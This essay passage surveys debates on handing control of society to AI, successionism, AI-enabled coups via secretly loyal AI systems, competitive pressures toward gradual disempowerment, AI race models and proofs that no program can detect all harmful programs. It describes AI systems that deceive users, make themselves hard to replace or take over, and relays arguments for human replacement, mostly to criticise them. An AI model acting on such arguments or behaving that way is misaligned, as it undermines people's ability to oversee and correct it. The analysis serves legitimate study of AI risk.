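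Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. He said he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of unconstrained recursive self-improvement, or of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he also defended Meta's conduct, saying that it had delayed a model for months and that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had called on all laboratories to spend most of their computing power on serving people instead of on recursive self-improvement. So Wang offered more than a slogan, though it is easy to call on others to act. OpenAI also became more specific on 30 November, when its leaders proposed limits on how far a superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, according to Business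 Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*

Anthropic is open to a similar charge. In the filing for its stock market listing, the company stated that each new Claude model directly speeds up the development of the next, and that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September.

Axios told Newsweek that it stood by its report. The report and the denial are compatible on the main point, since Amodei described his own opinions and Mills's sources described those of some of his staff. Amodei defended his earlier remark about weapons by pointing out that Anthropic had refused to let its existing models operate autonomous weapons, although the Straits Times said he had not addressed his earlier remarks. He did not mention his remark about life-critical cases, but his distinction might cover it if he meant tasks such as surgery or driving.

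Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* raises a harder problem for him. If legitimacy matters more than efficiency, a democratic process should first decide whether anyone builds machines that could replace people, and nobody has voted on that. Amodei could answer that elected governments are free to forbid such machines and have not. But their inaction does not necessarily mean they consent, particularly if the technology moves faster than they can legislate.

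### Electing an AI

Scott Alexander openly defends handover in *Against Against Handover*, an October 2026 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He rejects *successionism*, the view that AI should take over even at the cost of human lives or interests. His own position, which he calls "handoverism", is that people should put their own interests first, but that putting aligned AIs in positions of control might serve those interests well. He thinks of the state as a service provider. He argues that cities would use robots if they collected rubbish better than people, and he sees no reason to treat lawmaking differently.

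Alexander imagines a future Claude running for president against four human politicians. He assumes it is smarter than they are, cannot lie, wants nothing for itself, consults wiser people when it needs to, and agrees with you about policy more than they do. He asks whether you would really vote for one of the humans.

Amodei's comparison with autocracy does not answer this. An autocrat is objectionable mainly because citizens did not choose him and cannot remove him. Neither objection would apply to Claude if it won an election, served four years under a constitution and then had to face the voters again. Someone might still object that only people should hold office, though the argument from legitimacy would not support that objection. But whether voters could really remove Claude at the end of its term would depend on who, or what, commands the army and counts the votes.

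Alexander also discusses a parliament of AI delegates, each trained on one citizen's opinions. This would hardly hand over control, because citizens could overrule their delegates and vote directly whenever they liked. His most ambitious proposal clearly would hand over control. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes him as saying that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's.

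Teslo doubts that anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent, and asks how most of humanity would ever consent to its rule. Even if everyone alive voted for it, children born afterwards would live under a government they had not chosen and could not remove. The voters would also be using their freedom to give it up. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that the law should not enforce a contract by which a man sells himself into slavery, because respect for his choices cannot justify a choice that ends all his later ones. Alexander could reject the comparison because a slave's life is much worse than life under a benevolent AI would be, but he would then have to base his case on how well people would live rather than on their consent.

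### Worthy successors

The successionist case for giving up control does not depend on benefits to people. In *Mind Children* (1988) and later books, the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, who would inherit its culture and far surpass its abilities. He thought that people, like parents, should give the machines every advantage and step aside once they themselves had nothing more to contribute.

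Comparing AIs to our children is a better argument for treating them generously than for stepping aside for them. Good parents accept that their children will outlive them and may disagree with them, but nobody expects parents to die early so that their children can inherit. Parents also go on having other children and grandchildren, whereas human extinction would end every human family. And most people would have no say in choosing these heirs, because a few companies would have built them.

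Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues more modestly that doing so could make human lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would then continue in the universe after we die. This only requires the offspring to exist, so it gives people no reason to disappear first.

The philosopher Derek Shiller argues in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) that people should engineer their own extinction and let artificial creatures replace them. He starts from the principle that if people can give future generations a significantly better world while sacrificing comparatively little themselves, they have a strong moral reason to do so. He then supposes that people will soon be able to create artificial creatures with whatever physical and psychological traits they choose, and that these creatures could have better lives than humans. Since the planet's resources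 are limited, he concludes that people should leave them to the creatures. This wouldn't require killing anyone, because people could in principle stop having children.

This argument depends on whether the creatures would have lives that could go well or badly. If they only behaved as though they were happy, people would have given up the planet for nothing, and nobody would be left to discover the mistake. People also seem to lose more than Shiller's principle allows, since many want children and care about what happens to their community after they die.

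Philosophers also disagree about whether we have a reason to create beings because they would be happy. Some hold that morality asks us to make people happy but gives us no reason to create more happy people. On that view, it is no loss if these beings never exist, because nobody suffers from their absence.

Even someone who thinks more happiness is always better could prefer sharing the planet with artificial creatures to replacing everyone with them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the planet could support either 10 billion people with a well-being of 5 each or 100 billion artificial creatures with a well-being of 8 each. Replacing everyone would raise the total from 50 billion to 800 billion. Keeping a tenth of the resources for people would give 725 billion, about 9% less than full replacement. Someone who cared only about maximising the total would still choose full replacement,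 but anyone who also gives some weight to the survival of humanity, or to the chance that the creatures feel nothing, could easily accept a total 9% lower.

### From "will happen" to "should happen"

Some successionists say that replacement is coming whether or not people want it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which machines learn by trial and error, gave four reasons for expecting this. He argued that humanity has no single government or agreed view of how to run the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. Sutton allows that the successors might be augmented humans instead of AI.

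These reasons support a disputable prediction. The lack of a world government shows that nobody controls the outcome at present, but it does not show that control is impossible. States that disagree about nearly everything can still agree on one limit. The last step also needs more support, because clever people sometimes work for foolish bosses, which shows that intelligence alone does not always bring power.

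The abstract of a talk by Sutton (2026), in *The future of AI*, describes AI as possibly the inevitable next step in the development of the universe, "in which case it should be embraced". Even if the prediction is right, that conclusion does not follow. Everyone's death is inevitable, but nobody concludes that doctors should welcome it or hasten it. Inevitability can remove any duty to prevent an outcome, and it may then be wise to prepare for it and make peace with it. Taking pride in it requires the further claim that the successors would be good, and that claim needs support other than the prediction.

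Effective accelerationism ("e/acc"), an online movement that began in 2022, treats the prediction as a guide to what people should do. Its founders, including the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posted under the name Beff Jezos, drew on a proposal by another physicist, Jeremy England, that matter under a steady flow of energy tends to arrange itself in ways that absorb and dissipate more energy. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022) took this to mean that the universe favours larger and more intelligent civilisations, because these use more energy. It argued that people should follow this tendency rather than try to hold technology back, and it professed no special loyalty to biological life.

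If the tendency is a law of physics, nobody can disobey it, so a treaty that stopped all AI research would be as consistent with thermodynamics as a new data centre. If it is only a tendency, people can resist it, and they need a reason not to. Greater use of energy is a poor reason, since a forest fire uses more energy than the forest did before it burned. The movement also says that it wants to preserve consciousness, and the civilisation that used the most energy might contain no conscious beings.

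Telling people to accelerate something inevitable has a similar problem. If their efforts make no difference, the advice is pointless. If their efforts can change only the date, accelerationists have to show that sooner is better, even though a later date might leave more time for safety research. If their efforts can also change the outcome, the outcome was not inevitable.

Accelerationists have a better argument that does not depend on physics or fate. New technology has made people much richer and healthier, and any authority able to stop it might abuse that power. Sutton also warns against centralised control based on fear. These concerns are a reason to be careful about who controls technology, but they do not justify leaving it uncontrolled, since people can also steer it through competing firms, courts and elections.

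Believing that an outcome is inevitable can also change whether people think it is good. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, thinks this happened to another writer, Matthew Barnett. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit writes that Barnett once considered a certain AI future very bad and described how AI itself might help avert it by improving forecasting and coordination, but two years later treated that future as inevitable and good. Kulveit admits that he missed many of the posts in between, so Barnett may have had reasons for changing his mind.

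Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said in a lecture that people in the AI industry largely accept a future in which machines replace humans as the driving force of society. In his account, they accept it because they share an intuition that it is inevitable, not because they agree that it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). By contrast, Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk from AI depends on what builders and governments do, so he rejects the picture of AI as a roll of dice with fixed odds of disaster. Sutton goes further than most of the people Ball describes. His view, according to the title of an episode of Faggella's podcast, is that *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*.

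### Controlling minds

Another argument is that controlling AI could wrong the AI. Sutton has said that treating powerful AI systems as mere slaves would be unethical, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*. Sven Nyholm gives a more careful version of the worry in *A New Control Problem?* (2022), based on his contrast between controlling oneself and controlling others. He argues that wanting complete control over a robot becomes more troubling the more the robot resembles a human being, whereas most writers on AI safety assume that more control over AI is better.

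Even if robots have no feelings, he thinks, owning a perfectly obedient humanoid would at least *represent* something bad, much as a game about keeping slaves might. Designers therefore face a dilemma, because complete control looks safest but also ethically suspect. One way out is to build AI that works as an extension of the user's agency, so that controlling it is a kind of self-control. A navigation program that helps someone stick to her plans might qualify, but a robot butler probably would not.

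Vacek makes two replies in *Two remarks on the new AI control problem* (2023). The first is that safety requires only considerable control, not complete control, which is probably impossible anyway. The second is that considerable control over a human being is sometimes unobjectionable, for instance when one person acts on another's behalf or has to answer for what the other does, so considerable control over humanlike robots might be acceptable too.

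This shows that control over another mind is not always wrong, but not that control over AI would be like the acceptable cases. An employer has considerable control over what her staff do at work, but they can go home in the evening and resign if they want to. Parents control small children partly to raise adults whom they will no longer control. Neither limit would apply to control over an AI that could never refuse, leave or outgrow its position.

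How much that matters depends on whether AI systems have *moral status*, meaning that what happens to them matters for their own sake. If they don't, switching one off doesn't wrong it, and only Nyholm's worry about symbolism remains. Shiller's argument would also fail, because the successors would have no well-being to weigh against the loss of humanity.

If AI systems do have moral status, that could be a decisive reason not to own them and still give people no reason to accept their rule. A being that can suffer has a claim that people not make it suffer, but that doesn't entitle it to political power. Dogs have this claim, and nobody thinks they should choose the government. A being that has plans and understands its situation may also have a claim to run its own life, but that would not give it a right to run other people's lives. Opponents of slavery, for example, wanted the slaves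 to be free, not to rule over everyone.

If AIs would have a claim to freedom, that might also be a reason not to build them yet. A company that creates a mind with such a claim, but one too dangerous to set free, will have only bad choices. Designing the mind to enjoy obedience would spare it frustration, but many people would find a mind made to love servitude more disturbing than one that resented it.

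Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, examines these tensions in a series of essays, *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (2024). He opens with Timothy Treadwell, who spent many summers living among grizzly bears in Alaska, treating them as friends, before one killed him. Carlsmith admires Treadwell's gentleness towards creatures unlike himself but thinks Treadwell also needed a clear view of what bears are. He wants people to approach AI with the same combination of gentleness and realism, because an AI could deserve moral concern and still be ready to kill people.

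Carlsmith also takes up an objection by the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks that fear of AI is largely fear of descendants with unfamiliar values. Future humans will have unfamiliar values too, and few people propose to control them forever. Carlsmith does not think this removes the danger, since some values would lead to a worthless future. But he accepts that the reasoning behind the fear can justify too much distrust of other people. If any small difference in values becomes disastrous once an agent is powerful enough, then nobody can safely trust anyone else with that much power, because other people's values also differ from their own.

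He looks for an answer in the habits people have developed for living with those they disagree with, such as respecting boundaries, keeping agreements and sharing power. These habits do not require anyone to let an aggressor win. They suggest that people should prevent AI from taking over while looking for terms on which AI systems with different values could live decently alongside humans.

### Whose control

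Human control might also be dangerous for humans. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a handful of people seize power, even in an established democracy. Coups have always needed many soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI systems can do this work, the plotters no longer need those people to cooperate.

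They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Someone inside a company could give its AI systems a secret loyalty, which might survive as those systems helped build later ones and were sold to armed forces. Or a few people could have exclusive access to systems that are far better than everyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design. In all three cases the AI systems obey the plotters, and in the first two, better techniques for making AI obedient would help them.

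*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a related belief, the "dominance doctrine", which predicts that the first actor to develop sufficiently advanced AI will be able to overpower all its rivals. The doctrine assumes that the builders can keep the AI under their control. Anyone who finds it plausible has reason to worry about who the builders are, even if they worry much less about the AI going rogue.

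Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that guarding against the same danger may itself involve handing over control. Democracies are safe at present, he says, because soldiers and workers believe in democracy and would turn against a tyrant. AI soldiers would need the same belief. But if they were loyal to democracy itself rather than to any person or group, AI systems would be the final guarantee of the government, which he already considers a form of handover. He doubts that dividing command would work instead. If the president, the speaker of the House and the military chiefs all had to approve every order, they could agree to form an oligarchy.

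Davidson and his co-authors recommend measures that keep people in charge while limiting what any one person can do. AI systems should refuse to help with a coup, military systems should follow the law, independent experts should check for secret loyalties, and several institutions should have access to the most powerful capabilities. A machine that refuses an unlawful order limits the person who gave it without taking power itself, just as a conscript does when he refuses to fire on a crowd.

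A calculation with invented figures shows why sharing control can work better than Alexander suggests. Suppose each keyholder independently has a 10% chance of joining a plot and a 5% chance of being absent or unwilling when a lawful order needs approval.

| Who must approve an order | Chance that a plot succeeds | Chance that a lawful order fails |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 10% | 5% |
| All three of three people | 0.1% | 14% |
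| Any seven of ten people | about 0.001% | about 0.1% |

Requiring everyone's approval makes plots harder but also lets one person block the government. The seven-of-ten rule does better on both counts than a single commander, but this assumes the ten decide independently. If one leader appoints all ten, they may join his plot together, and its chance of success rises back towards 10%. Alexander's oligarchs have a similar reason to act together, because they would gain control of everything. Shared control therefore needs keyholders who would lose from a coup and who owe their positions to different groups, such as courts, opposition parties and other countries.

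The same care has to extend to whoever can retrain the machines. If a president alone can rewrite their instructions, they will refuse to help with a coup only until he does so. If nobody can, people have permanently handed over that part of the state's power. Requiring a broad majority and a slow process to change the instructions, as many countries do for their constitutions, would avoid both problems.

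## Why competition can decide outcomes that nobody chose

People can lose control of an outcome without anyone taking it from them. When each person does what makes sense for themselves, the result can be one that they all dislike and that none of them can change alone. Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, calls these situations multipolar traps. He uses the name of Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice, for whatever keeps such a system going, though his point is that nobody is running it.

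His clearest example is an imaginary lake with a thousand fish farms. Each farm earns $1,000 a month, but its waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so a thousand polluting farms earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month to run. If every owner runs one, each earns $700. But an owner who switches his filter off saves $300 and loses only $1 to his own waste, so he gains $299 whatever the others do. The other farms lose $999 between them. If every owner reasons this way, they all end up with nothing again. A voluntary pact fails too, because each owner does best when everyone else signs and he doesn't.

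Alexander also describes a country, based on a remark by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and must help kill anyone who disobeys, complains or fails to enforce the rules. Every citizen hates this but complies for fear of the others. This trap is easier to escape than the one at the lake, because if the citizens all learned that the others were going to stop, they would gladly stop too, whereas a fish farmer who learned that the others would run their filters would still switch off his own. An AI company that would slow down if its rivals did is like the citizens and needs only assurance that they will, but a company that would use the chance to pull ahead is like the farmers and will slow down only if it faces a penalty.

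The blog Nintil objects that Alexander seems to assume people are entirely selfish, and that niceness could win if they were only 95% selfish. If that means an owner values a neighbour's dollar at 5% of his own, it would not save the lake. He would still gain $299 by switching off the filter, and would count the harm to his neighbours as a loss of only about $50. He would leave the filter running only if he valued their dollars at about 30% of his own or more. But even a wholly selfish owner would vote for a rule enforced by fines, because he would earn $700 with it and nothing without it.

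### Growth without a decision

The fish farmers decide to pollute, but competition can also transform a market in which no firm ever changes its policy. Suppose, with invented figures, that firms that keep a person approving decisions grow by 10% a year, while firms that delegate those decisions to AI grow by 50% and start with 1% of the market. The ratio of the delegating firms' sales to everyone else's starts at 1 to 99 and grows each year by a factor of 1.5/1.1, or about 1.36. They hold half the market after t years, where (1.5/1.1)^t = 99, so it takes them about 14.8 years.

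The cautious firms are four times as large after 15 years as they were at the start, but they have become a minority. A rule could prevent this without banning delegation, for example by taxing it enough to cancel the extra growth. Both groups would then grow by 10% a year, and the delegating firms would stay at 1% of the market indefinitely. Weaker rules have less effect, and the table gives the delegating firms' market share under each rule.

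| Year | No rule | Rule cuts their growth to 20% | Rule cancels the advantage in 90% of the market | Rule cancels the advantage everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 18% | 2% | 3% | 1% |
| 15 | 51% | 4% | 10% | 1% |
| 20 | 83% | 5% | 34% | 1% |
| 25 | 96% | 8% | 70% | 1% |

A rule covering nine-tenths of the market delays the halfway point by only about seven years if firms in the remaining tenth can sell everywhere. Cutting the advantage to ten percentage points delays that point to about year 53.

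The example assumes that delegation stays profitable. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that poorly controlled AI will often be bad business. Self-driving cars offer some support, since Uber and General Motors both gave up their robotaxi programmes after serious accidents, while the more cautious Waymo kept expanding. But an accident on a public street is easy to see and expensive for the company. Competition gives firms much less reason to be careful when the harm is slow or falls on someone else.

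Farming may have spread through this kind of competition. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses it as the main precedent for an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so their numbers grew and they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than the people they displaced, but Stone Age people had no way to decide together whether farming should spread.

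Inefficient practices sometimes survive competition. Assadi points out that many countries still restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, though this probably makes them less competitive. Such practices may survive because people today live far above subsistence and can tolerate some inefficiency. Technology may also change too fast for competition to weed out poorly adapted practices. Neither condition has to last. If growth eventually stopped and populations caught up with resources, societies could devote less to anything that didn't help them compete.

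In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom describes where competition might lead. He imagines that people have copied their minds into computers and can alter or duplicate them. Some of these minds still care about things like friendship, art and play, while others do only what helps them multiply. In one scenario, minds hand more and more of their thinking to specialised modules, until a rich, complicated economy contains nobody who is conscious. In another, they stay conscious but give up everything except work. People may have evolved a taste for music and jokes partly because these show off a good brain, but a digital mind might not need them if it could prove its quality by letting someone inspect it.

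Robin Hanson, on his blog Overcoming Bias, replied to Alexander that competition has governed life on Earth for four billion years without destroying everything of value. He thinks that most creatures with brains have, on average, had lives worth living. This is a good reason not to assume that competition always ends in ruin. It is weaker evidence about Bostrom's scenarios, because no animal could remove its own capacity for pleasure and keep the useful parts of its mind. Carlsmith leaves open the empirical question of how uncompetitive the various kinds of goodness are.

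### Selection among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applies evolutionary reasoning to AI systems themselves in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection requires that things vary, that they pass on their traits, and that those traits affect how many copies they leave. AI development meets all three conditions. Companies build many versions, later versions inherit code and data from earlier ones, and customers use more copies of the ones that perform best. Hendrycks expects competition to favour systems that need little supervision and, in time, systems that spread at people's expense, for instance by deceiving their users or making themselves hard to replace.

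Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue in *The selfish machine?* (2024) that this process is more like the domestication of dogs than evolution in the wild. People bred dogs to be docile and may select AI for docility too. But Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that reproduced without human supervision could be very dangerous.

The comparison with dogs works for traits that buyers can see and dislike, such as biting. But a shop may not notice that its sales program talks lonely customers into buying things they don't need, or it may notice and be pleased with the revenue. So Hendrycks's conclusion depends more on what people can observe and what they reward than on whether they do the selecting.

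### A race between two teams

Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race to build the first powerful AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams.

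Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety level s, its rival can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − d. Overtaking is therefore worth at most s − d to the rival, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. The rival will overtake if s − d is greater than (1 − e)s, that is, if s is greater than d/e. The highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is d/e, or 1 if d/e is greater than 1.

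If, for illustration, the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. Both teams would do better if both took full precautions. The leader's expected value would rise from 0.6 to 1 and the rival's from 0.3 to 0.5. But the leader doesn't take full precautions, because the rival could then win by cutting its own safety level to just under 0.7, which would raise its expected value from 0.5 to almost 0.7. With the same lead, the chance of disaster is 70% at enmity 1 and zero at enmity 0.3 or below.

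More teams can make the race more dangerous. More surprisingly, more information can too. Suppose two teams have enmity 1 and capabilities that are random numbers between 0 and 1. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level only as high as its lead. The lead averages one third, so the average chance of disaster rises to about 67%.

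Treaty inspections could help teams keep an agreement by giving them information about a rival's precautions. The model finds that information about a rival's capability makes an unregulated race worse, but its teams cannot make agreements. The model also exaggerates the danger when it sets enmity at 1, which means that a team considers its rival's safe success no better than a catastrophe. Few people can believe that about a competitor, so reducing hostility might improve safety as much as slowing the teams down.

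### How people could stop mattering

Most of these models concern companies and the AI systems they build. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and five co-authors argue that similar pressures could turn a whole society away from human interests. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well largely because those institutions needed people to work, take part and obey. AI could remove that need, even if no AI system tried to seize power.

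In the economy, people have influence because firms need their labour and want their money. Earlier machines replaced some kinds of work and created others. An AI that could do nearly everything more cheaply than people would take the new jobs as well. Firms that kept people on would lose business to firms that didn't, and as wages fell, people's spending would make up less of the demand that firms compete to meet. Chin and colleagues note that Kulveit's group distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In a hypothetical example, if the economy grew tenfold while people's share of its income fell from all of it to a fifth, they would be twice as rich but have much less say in what the economy produced. If their share fell to a twentieth, they would have half as much income as before.

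Culture has depended on people to make it, pass it on and enjoy it. This has limited how harmful it could become, because a custom that killed everyone who followed it would die with them. AI systems can already write, compose and keep people company. If they came to produce, choose and spread most culture, ideas could flourish whether or not they were good for people. A lonely person might prefer an AI companion to a difficult friend, and companies would compete to make the companion people preferred.

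States have needed citizens to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices. Rulers who depend on people for these things have to give them something in return, and protests and strikes work partly because the state can't run without the people who join them. A government that got its revenue from AI companies and its soldiers and officials from AI systems would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and his co-authors compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue, many of which are not very accountable to their citizens. Governments could reach this point entirely through lawful attempts to save money, without a coup.

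People usually protect themselves from one of these institutions by using another. If employers mistreat them, they turn to the state, and if the state mistreats them, they organise and complain. Kulveit and his co-authors think these defences could fail together, with each failure making the next more likely. Companies that had replaced their workers would have more money to lobby governments. Governments that depended on those companies for revenue would be reluctant to restrain them, especially if other countries were racing ahead. AI-made media could then persuade people that all this was normal, so they would not ask for new laws.

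Narayanan and Kapoor give reason to doubt the first step. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, while many people move into jobs directing and checking it. If so, people would have time to notice the problem and would keep some bargaining power. This reply depends on AI staying well short of replacing people, and Kulveit's group consider the case where it doesn't.

People could also live on what they own. If AI systems did all the work and citizens held shares in them, wages could disappear while human incomes grew. But most people own little, so the wealth would have to reach them through the state, and their incomes would depend on whether the state still responded to them. Norway shows that a government can collect vast oil revenues and remain democratic. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, which suggests that institutions can outlast the pressures that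 produced them. But the Norwegian state still needs Norwegians to work as soldiers, nurses and clerks.

Another objection is that AI systems that served their users' interests would warn them that they were losing influence and help them resist. This would help people who didn't know what was happening, but not the fish farmers, who already understand their situation. A good adviser would tell each farmer to switch off his filter, unless it could negotiate a binding agreement with the other farmers' advisers.

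### Orders that nobody directs

Some of the best things people have were not planned by anyone. The economist Friedrich Hayek made this case in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without knowing why. No planner could have gathered what each manufacturer knows about where it can do without tin. Hayek later described markets, language and much of the law as *spontaneous orders*, which people produce through their actions without anyone designing them. Michael Polanyi argued in *The Republic of Science* (1962) that science works this way too, with each researcher choosing problems based on what the others have found. If Hayek and Polanyi are right, trying to take control of a process that nobody directs may well make things worse.

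The usual reply is that these orders run inside rules that people can change. This is largely true of markets, which rest on laws about property, contracts and fraud. Hayek accepted in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that a state may ban poisonous materials or limit working hours without destroying competition, so by his reasoning a state could also require filters on the lake. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973), he accepted that law which develops case by case can go wrong and need a legislature to correct it. The reply also fits science, where journals can require researchers to share their data and governments can forbid experiments on people without their consent.

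Languages change largely without anyone controlling them. The French Academy has spent decades discouraging English words, with little success. Turkey changed its alphabet by law in 1928, but governments rarely change the way people talk. Yet hardly anyone feels threatened by this lack of control, and the reason seems to be that a word survives only if people find it worth saying. Similarly, a shop survives if people buy from it, and a theory survives if scientists find it convincing. Spontaneous orders like these have served people partly because people chose what survived.

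Gradual disempowerment would change whose goals prices reflect. A market in which AI systems bought from other AI systems could be as orderly as the one Hayek described, with prices that carried as much information, but the information would be about what the AI systems were trying to get. Hayek's argument against central planning would still hold, but it would no longer be a reason to expect good results for people.

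The reply is also weak because people can change the rules only where some authority makes them. A parliament can change them within a country, but there is no parliament between countries, and the firms in the table that escaped the rule took over the market anyway.

### One power over everyone

In 2004, Bostrom argued that in some circumstances only a globally coordinated policy could prevent the worst outcomes, by changing which ways of life succeeded. It might tax beings that did nothing but multiply and subsidise those that still cared about other things. The policy would need a *singleton*, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can defeat any threat to its supremacy. This could be a democratic world government, a dictator or a superintelligence. In *What Is a Singleton?*, Bostrom says that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and that a good one would solve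 coordination problems that many independent powers perhaps could not.

Alexander argues that a central authority that sees everything can coordinate everyone but may turn out to be Stalin, while a world without one stays stuck in its traps. He still wants a "Gardener" over the whole universe. Carlsmith concludes that Alexander is willing to risk Stalin, at least to a substantial degree, and that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, is too. Yudkowsky thinks someone will have to use AI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. His example of how much power this would take is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI, though he doesn't advocate it. Carlsmith asks what else someone with that much power could do.

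A world tyranny would be harder to end than a national one. Bryan Caplan, an economist, argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a world government would make lasting totalitarianism more likely, because it would have no freer neighbours to show its subjects and officials that life could be better. No foreign enemy could defeat it, and dissidents would have nowhere to flee. Nor would a world government abolish competition, since officials would still compete to run it, and the kindest would not necessarily win.

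The race itself could produce a singleton. In the dominance doctrine, as Amadori and colleagues describe it, the first state to automate AI research might turn a small lead into one nobody could close, then use threats or force to shut down every other AI programme. That would end the race, but the winner would be whoever had taken the most successful risks, and the rest of the world would not have chosen it.

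Assadi considers two ways out that concentrate less power than world government would. One is strong coordination among independent actors. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They watched one another and enforced the rules themselves. States have similarly coordinated to limit CFCs, which damage the ozone layer. The other is a strong advantage for defence, which would let a society keep a less competitive way of life because nobody could take its territory. Living on remote islands once protected some hunter-gatherers from farmers in this way.

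If competition will decide the future unless one of these three conditions holds, the chance that it will is at least the chance that all three are missing. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is an 80% chance of no world government, a 60% chance that coordination also fails in that case, and a 70% chance that defence then offers no protection either. Multiplying these gives about 34%. If each condition instead had a 64% chance of holding when the ones before it failed, the result would be below 5%, even without near certainty of a world government.

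That is a reason to try the less dangerous routes before the most dangerous one. Countries can agree to remove one competitive advantage, such as the gain from leaving people out of military decisions, without giving anyone a monopoly of force. But such agreements may be hard to enforce. Alanya's fishers could see each other's boats, while a government that secretly lets AI run its army may be much harder to catch, and a penalty strong enough to deter a nuclear power would itself be dangerous. If such agreements proved impossible to enforce, Bostrom's remedy would become harder to dismiss, and people would have to compare the risk of a permanent tyranny with the risk of a future determined by competition.

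## Formal results on controlling a more capable machine

Even if every country agreed to keep people in charge of AI, people would still have to control machines that might be far more capable than they are. Researchers have tried to determine mathematically whether this is possible. They have proved that no program can detect every harmful program, worked out how many responses a controller needs, and analysed a game in which a machine decides whether to let a person switch it off. All of these results rest on assumptions that real systems may not meet.

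### A perfect detector of harmful programs

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) ask whether a program could screen a superintelligence and let it run only when it would do no harm. The screening program, Harm(R, D), takes any program R and its input D, which for a superintelligence might describe the state of the whole world. It must always determine, correctly and in finite time, whether running R on D would harm people.

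A five-step proof shows that Harm cannot exist because it would solve the halting problem, which is to work out, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case.

1. Take any program T and any input I. Nobody needs to know whether T stops when it runs on I.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which runs T on I and then, if T ever stops, does something that harms people. T runs in isolation, so it can't harm anyone itself.
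3. HaltHarm therefore harms people if and only if T stops.
4. So anyone who ran Harm on HaltHarm would find out whether T stops.
5. T and I could be anything, so Harm would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) give a more direct version in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. If someone had written a checker that could always tell whether a program would do harm, a programmer could put a copy of it inside a new program, which would run the checker on its own code. The new program would then do harm if the verdict was "harmless" and do nothing if the verdict was "harmful", so the checker would be wrong either way.

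Alfonseca and colleagues apply their theorem to superintelligence by assuming that it could run any program on any input, and that at least one thing it could do would harm people. They conclude that no single algorithm can contain it in every case. The press release from the research society that employed two of them was headlined *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, which goes well beyond the theorem. Henry Gordon Rice had proved in 1953 that the same limit applies to every question about what programs do, unless the answer is the same for all programs. For example, no single algorithm can determine for every program whether it ever prints the word "hello", though programmers answer that question about their own programs every day.

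The proof also requires the checker to stop every harmful program and allow every harmless one. Engineers can drop the second requirement. A checker could approve a program only after finding a proof that it was harmless, and refuse everything else. Such a checker need never approve a harmful program, and the theorem does not rule it out. But it would have to refuse some harmless programs too, and its practical value would depend on whether it could approve any useful ones.

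### Systems designed for checking

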